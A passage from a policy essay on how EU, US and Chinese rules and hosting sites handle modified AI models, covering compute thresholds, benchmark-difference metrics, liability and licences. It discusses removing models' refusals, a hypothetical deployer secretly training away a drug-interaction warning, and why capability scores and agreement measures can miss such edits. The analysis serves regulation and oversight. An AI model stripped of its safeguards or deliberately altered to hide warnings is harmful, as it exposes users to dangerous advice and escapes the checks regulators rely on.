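To apply it, Hacker and Holweg use an engineering method called failure mode and effects analysis. The modifier lists the ways the product could fail and considers how serious each would be, how often it would happen and how hard it would be to detect. Engineers commonly score each of these from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores. The missing drug warning might score 9 for seriousness, 2 for frequency and 9 for difficulty of detection, which gives 162. An assistant that is sometimes too chatty might score 1, 8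 and 1, which gives 8. The pharmacy's edit would stand out, even though it affects few customers and takes hardly any compute.

This works best for honest mistakes. A pharmacy that accidentally trained away the warning might find the problem while preparing its list, but one that removed the warning deliberately would leave that change off the list. Hacker and Holweg also propose a database of general-purpose models and their modifications, which would at least help an investigator find the right original model to compare against.

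Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, looked for a way to measure the change itself. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published the study, though it doesn't represent the Commission's position. Their preferred method scores both versions of a model in four broad areas of ability and adds up the differences:

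d = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + |a₄ − b₄|

Here the a's are the original model's scores and the b's are the altered model's. Suppose a model scores 4, 3, 5 and 4 originally, and 4, 3, 4.8 and 4 after someone removes its refusals. The total difference is only 0.2, although the model may have gone from refusing most harmful requests to refusing almost none. This is because the scores measure a model's capabilities, not its tendency to refuse. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding measures of a model's tendencies but leave that to future work.

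They also consider comparing the two versions' answers to individual questions. Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so this method subtracts the agreement that unrelated models of the same accuracy would show:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose both versions choose the right answer to 80% of questions with four options. Two unrelated models with that accuracy would agree about 65% of the time. If the two versions agree 90% of the time, κ is (0.90 − 0.65) ÷ 0.35, or about 0.71, where 1 means perfect agreement. The method detects that the versions get different questions wrong, which can't be seen from their equal scores.

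But if the pharmacy's edit changes one answer in a test of 3,000 questions, κ is still about 0.999, so the regulator would have to know to test drug interactions. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the ability scores because general-purpose models are supposed to do many things, and testing every subject in detail would be impractical.

They leave it to policymakers to decide how different a modified model must be to count as new. They also consider cheaper substitutes for testing, such as the amount of compute or data a modifier used, but call for experiments on how well these predict changes in behaviour. They warn that adding knowledge or skills to a model is much harder than removing them. A single compute threshold ignores this difference, so it is especially likely to miss unlearning and other removals.

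### Duties that depend on the use

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, the finished products that people build around models. The strictest apply to high-risk systems, such as tools for choosing job applicants and some medical devices. Under Article 25, regardless of how much compute it uses, a company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or adapts another system for a high-risk purpose.

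CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European think tank, describes a company that builds a tool for ranking job applicants on top of a general-purpose chatbot. The new purpose makes the company the provider of a high-risk system, even if nobody has changed the model's weights. The company's position is less clear if staff only use the chatbot to summarise applications and then rank the candidates themselves. CERRE warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers.

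A modification to a system that is already high-risk is substantial if the provider's original assessment didn't plan for it and it either affects compliance with the rules or changes the system's purpose. CERRE wants official guidance on how to apply this test, and lists fine-tuning, unlearning, new hidden instructions and altered filters among the changes that might matter. The test is much better suited to cheap edits than the one-third test. An employer that removed a recruitment tool's refusals might have to assess it again, particularly as Fafuła found that removing refusals can shift a model's judgement on unrelated tasks.

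Even so, small changes can be missed. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses four AI systems from different suppliers, and one of them estimates how risky an operation will be. Its supplier updates it in a way the original assessment allowed. A second system uses those estimates to decide when to alert nurses, and it now performs worse although nobody has changed it. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification.

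A provider can also describe future changes broadly in its first assessment, so that fewer count as substantial later. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that anyone will soon be able to guarantee in advance how much fine-tuning will change a model, so regulators should be sceptical of very broad descriptions. CERRE received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in how heavy these duties are. Its examples are still useful, even to readers who disagree with its recommendations.

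The original provider of a system must help a company that becomes the new provider by sharing technical documents, known faults and access for testing. It can avoid this duty with a single sentence clearly stating that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, which can leave the new provider to find the system's faults alone. The Act also requires the maker of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplied the model, even when the model is open and general-purpose. It is hard to see how this will work when a bank has simply downloaded the model.

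Many worrying edits would fall outside these rules. The pharmacy's assistant might be high-risk if it counted as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, but perhaps not if it was a general shopping assistant that also answered questions about tablets. The high-risk uses in education mainly concern decisions about pupils, such as admissions and grading, so a history tutor that never mentions a massacre could also fall outside. The Act's transparency rules would require the tutor's provider to let pupils know they are talking to an AI, but not that somebody has altered it. The 2026 amendments also delayed the high-risk rules until late 2027 or 2028.

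### Bans based on what a system does

One of the 2026 amendments covers a kind of altered model that has already done clear harm. It bans anyone from offering an AI system intended to produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a system that lacks reasonable safeguards and will predictably produce such images without significant technical modification.

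This wording separates the developer from the modifier quite well. The developer of an ordinary image model doesn't break the ban merely because somebody could retrain it to undress people. Someone who retrains it for that purpose and sells the result does break the ban, no matter how little compute the change took, and an open-source licence is no defence.

Similar rules for language models would be harder to write because a fake intimate image is easy to recognise, while the same chemistry answer may help either a student or a poisoner.

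An older ban might cover the pharmacy chain. The Act prohibits AI systems that use purposefully deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. Removing a warning to sell more ibuprofen could arguably qualify. If the chain had removed the warning by accident, the ban probably wouldn't apply, although the danger to the customer would be the same.

### Paying for the damage

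The Commission's guidelines don't apply to liability, so modifiers who stay well below the compute threshold may still have to compensate people they harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured customer has to show that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

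Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who substantially modifies a general-purpose model becomes a manufacturer under the directive. They also want the two laws to use the same test, so that anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act also becomes a new manufacturer. A shared test would be simpler for companies, but using the one-third rule would be a mistake. Under that rule, the pharmacy chain would be neither a provider nor a manufacturer, and the customer might have to pursue a developer whose original model gave the warning correctly. Hacker and Holweg avoid this problem because their test also depends on the harm a change could cause.

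The customer would still need evidence, ideally from a comparison of the assistant with its base model. Someone harmed by a hobbyist's free model has a weaker position, because the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. They would have to find the hobbyist and rely on ordinary negligence law.

### Licences and download sites

Developers can set their own conditions through licences. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets people alter and sell a model as long as they keep the copyright notice, so Perplexity didn't need permission to make R1 1776. Meta's stricter Llama licences forbid a range of harmful uses and require anyone who distributes a variant to pass on the terms. But it is up to Meta to enforce them, and a customer who receives bad advice from a variant can't. Meta has little reason to sue hobbyists who break the terms,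 even if it can find them.

Licences can also change who has duties under the AI Act. A developer that bans all modification of its model loses the open-source exemptions, which require it to let people use, modify and distribute the model. If a developer outside Europe clearly excludes the EU market, and a company then builds the model into a product and sells it there, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. A small firm that overlooked a line in the licence could therefore acquire duties for an entire model without retraining it.

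Download sites have more immediate power over popular variants. The Commission's guidelines treat whoever develops and uploads a model as its provider, not the site that stores it, so the sites rely largely on their own rules. Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It is unclear when this ban covers a model that somebody has changed only to stop it refusing requests.

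Hugging Face's decisions in autumn 2026 didn't clarify who is answerable for an altered model. In early October it removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised offensive cyber use. But in November Stokel-Walker found that another altered GLM-5.3 from the same uploader was still available to anyone who accepted its conditions, as was the uploader's "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1. Other people's models that were openly described as being for offensive use were also still there. Hugging Face didn't respond when he asked why it had removed one such model and not others.

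Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, acknowledged to Stokel-Walker that a determined attacker could remove a model's refusals without help, but he said that offering the altered model to everyone was different. The site's rules matter most for people who wouldn't make such a model themselves but might download one.

A model removed from one site can also reappear on another. According to 404 Media, Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors, and users then moved them to Hugging Face. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the models were still there more than a week after 404 Media's story appeared. Payment companies evidently have some influence over model hosts, but less over a site that can let people download models without paying.

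Services that run altered models for customers are easier to supervise than anonymous uploaders, because they have accounts, bills and usually a company behind them. They could also verify their customers' identities. Abliteration.ai hadn't yet introduced robust identity checks when it launched its service in September 2026, according to SC Media.

### The United States and China

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, also uses a compute threshold. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any fine-tuning they add to an earlier model. The threshold is about 16 times the compute used to train the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, so the law won't cover someone who removes that model's refusals.

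The federal Take It Down Act, also from 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law covers the images, while the EU's new ban also covers the systems that make them. Neither American law requires the pharmacy chain to test its assistant, though the customer could still sue under ordinary injury law.

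Under China's Interim Measures, a company that runs an altered model for the Chinese public is responsible for its output, including political content, no matter who trained the original. This regulates a deployer like the pharmacy chain more directly than counting compute does, because the rule applies however the company changed the model. The rule doesn't cover people who use a model privately.

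Tse and colleagues cite recommendations on open models from TC260, a Chinese standards body. TC260 wants developers and open-source communities to work together to disclose risks, define prohibited uses and clarify who has which security duties. This is advice, and it is much less specific than the EU's test for when someone who modifies a model becomes responsible.

### Private users and hobbyists

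The table shows who each rule applies to, what they would need to know to comply, and how the rule affects someone who alters a model at home and does not share it.

| Rule | Whom it reaches | What they need to know | Private user of a local copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU one-third test | Modifiers who offer a heavily retrained model | The compute behind the original and the change | Escapes |
| EU high-risk rules | Companies that sell, alter or repurpose a high-risk system | The system's purpose and what its first assessment covered | Escapes |
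| EU ban on intimate-image systems | People who offer such systems or use them professionally | What the system is for and what it predictably produces | Escapes the AI Act, but not criminal law |
| EU product liability | Manufacturers, including substantial modifiers on Hacker and Holweg's reading | Whether the product is safe for its users | Escapes |
| Developers' licences | Anyone who uses or distributes the model under the licence | The terms for every model it came from | Bound in principle, but hard to find |
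| Hugging Face's content policy | Uploaders | What the site considers a prohibited purpose | Escapes |
| California's 2025 law | Developers of the largest models | Their own training compute | Escapes |
| China's Interim Measures | Companies that offer a service to the public | What the service may say and whether they must register it | Escapes |

The AI Act deliberately leaves out people who use AI for purely personal purposes. Enforcing it against them would mean searching the home computers of people who have mostly done nothing wrong. Someone who uses a private model to commit fraud or plan an attack can still be prosecuted, whether or not they altered the weights.

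Hobbyists who share altered models are a harder case. The Act's rules on offering a model apply to supply "in the course of a commercial activity", which can include giving it away. A company that publishes a free model to attract customers probably qualifies, but someone who uploads variants as a hobby may not. Most downloads of uncensored models come from a few accounts. If the people who run them have no commercial purpose, they may have no duties under the Act and answer mainly to Hugging Face, despite being some of the most influential distributors of altered models.
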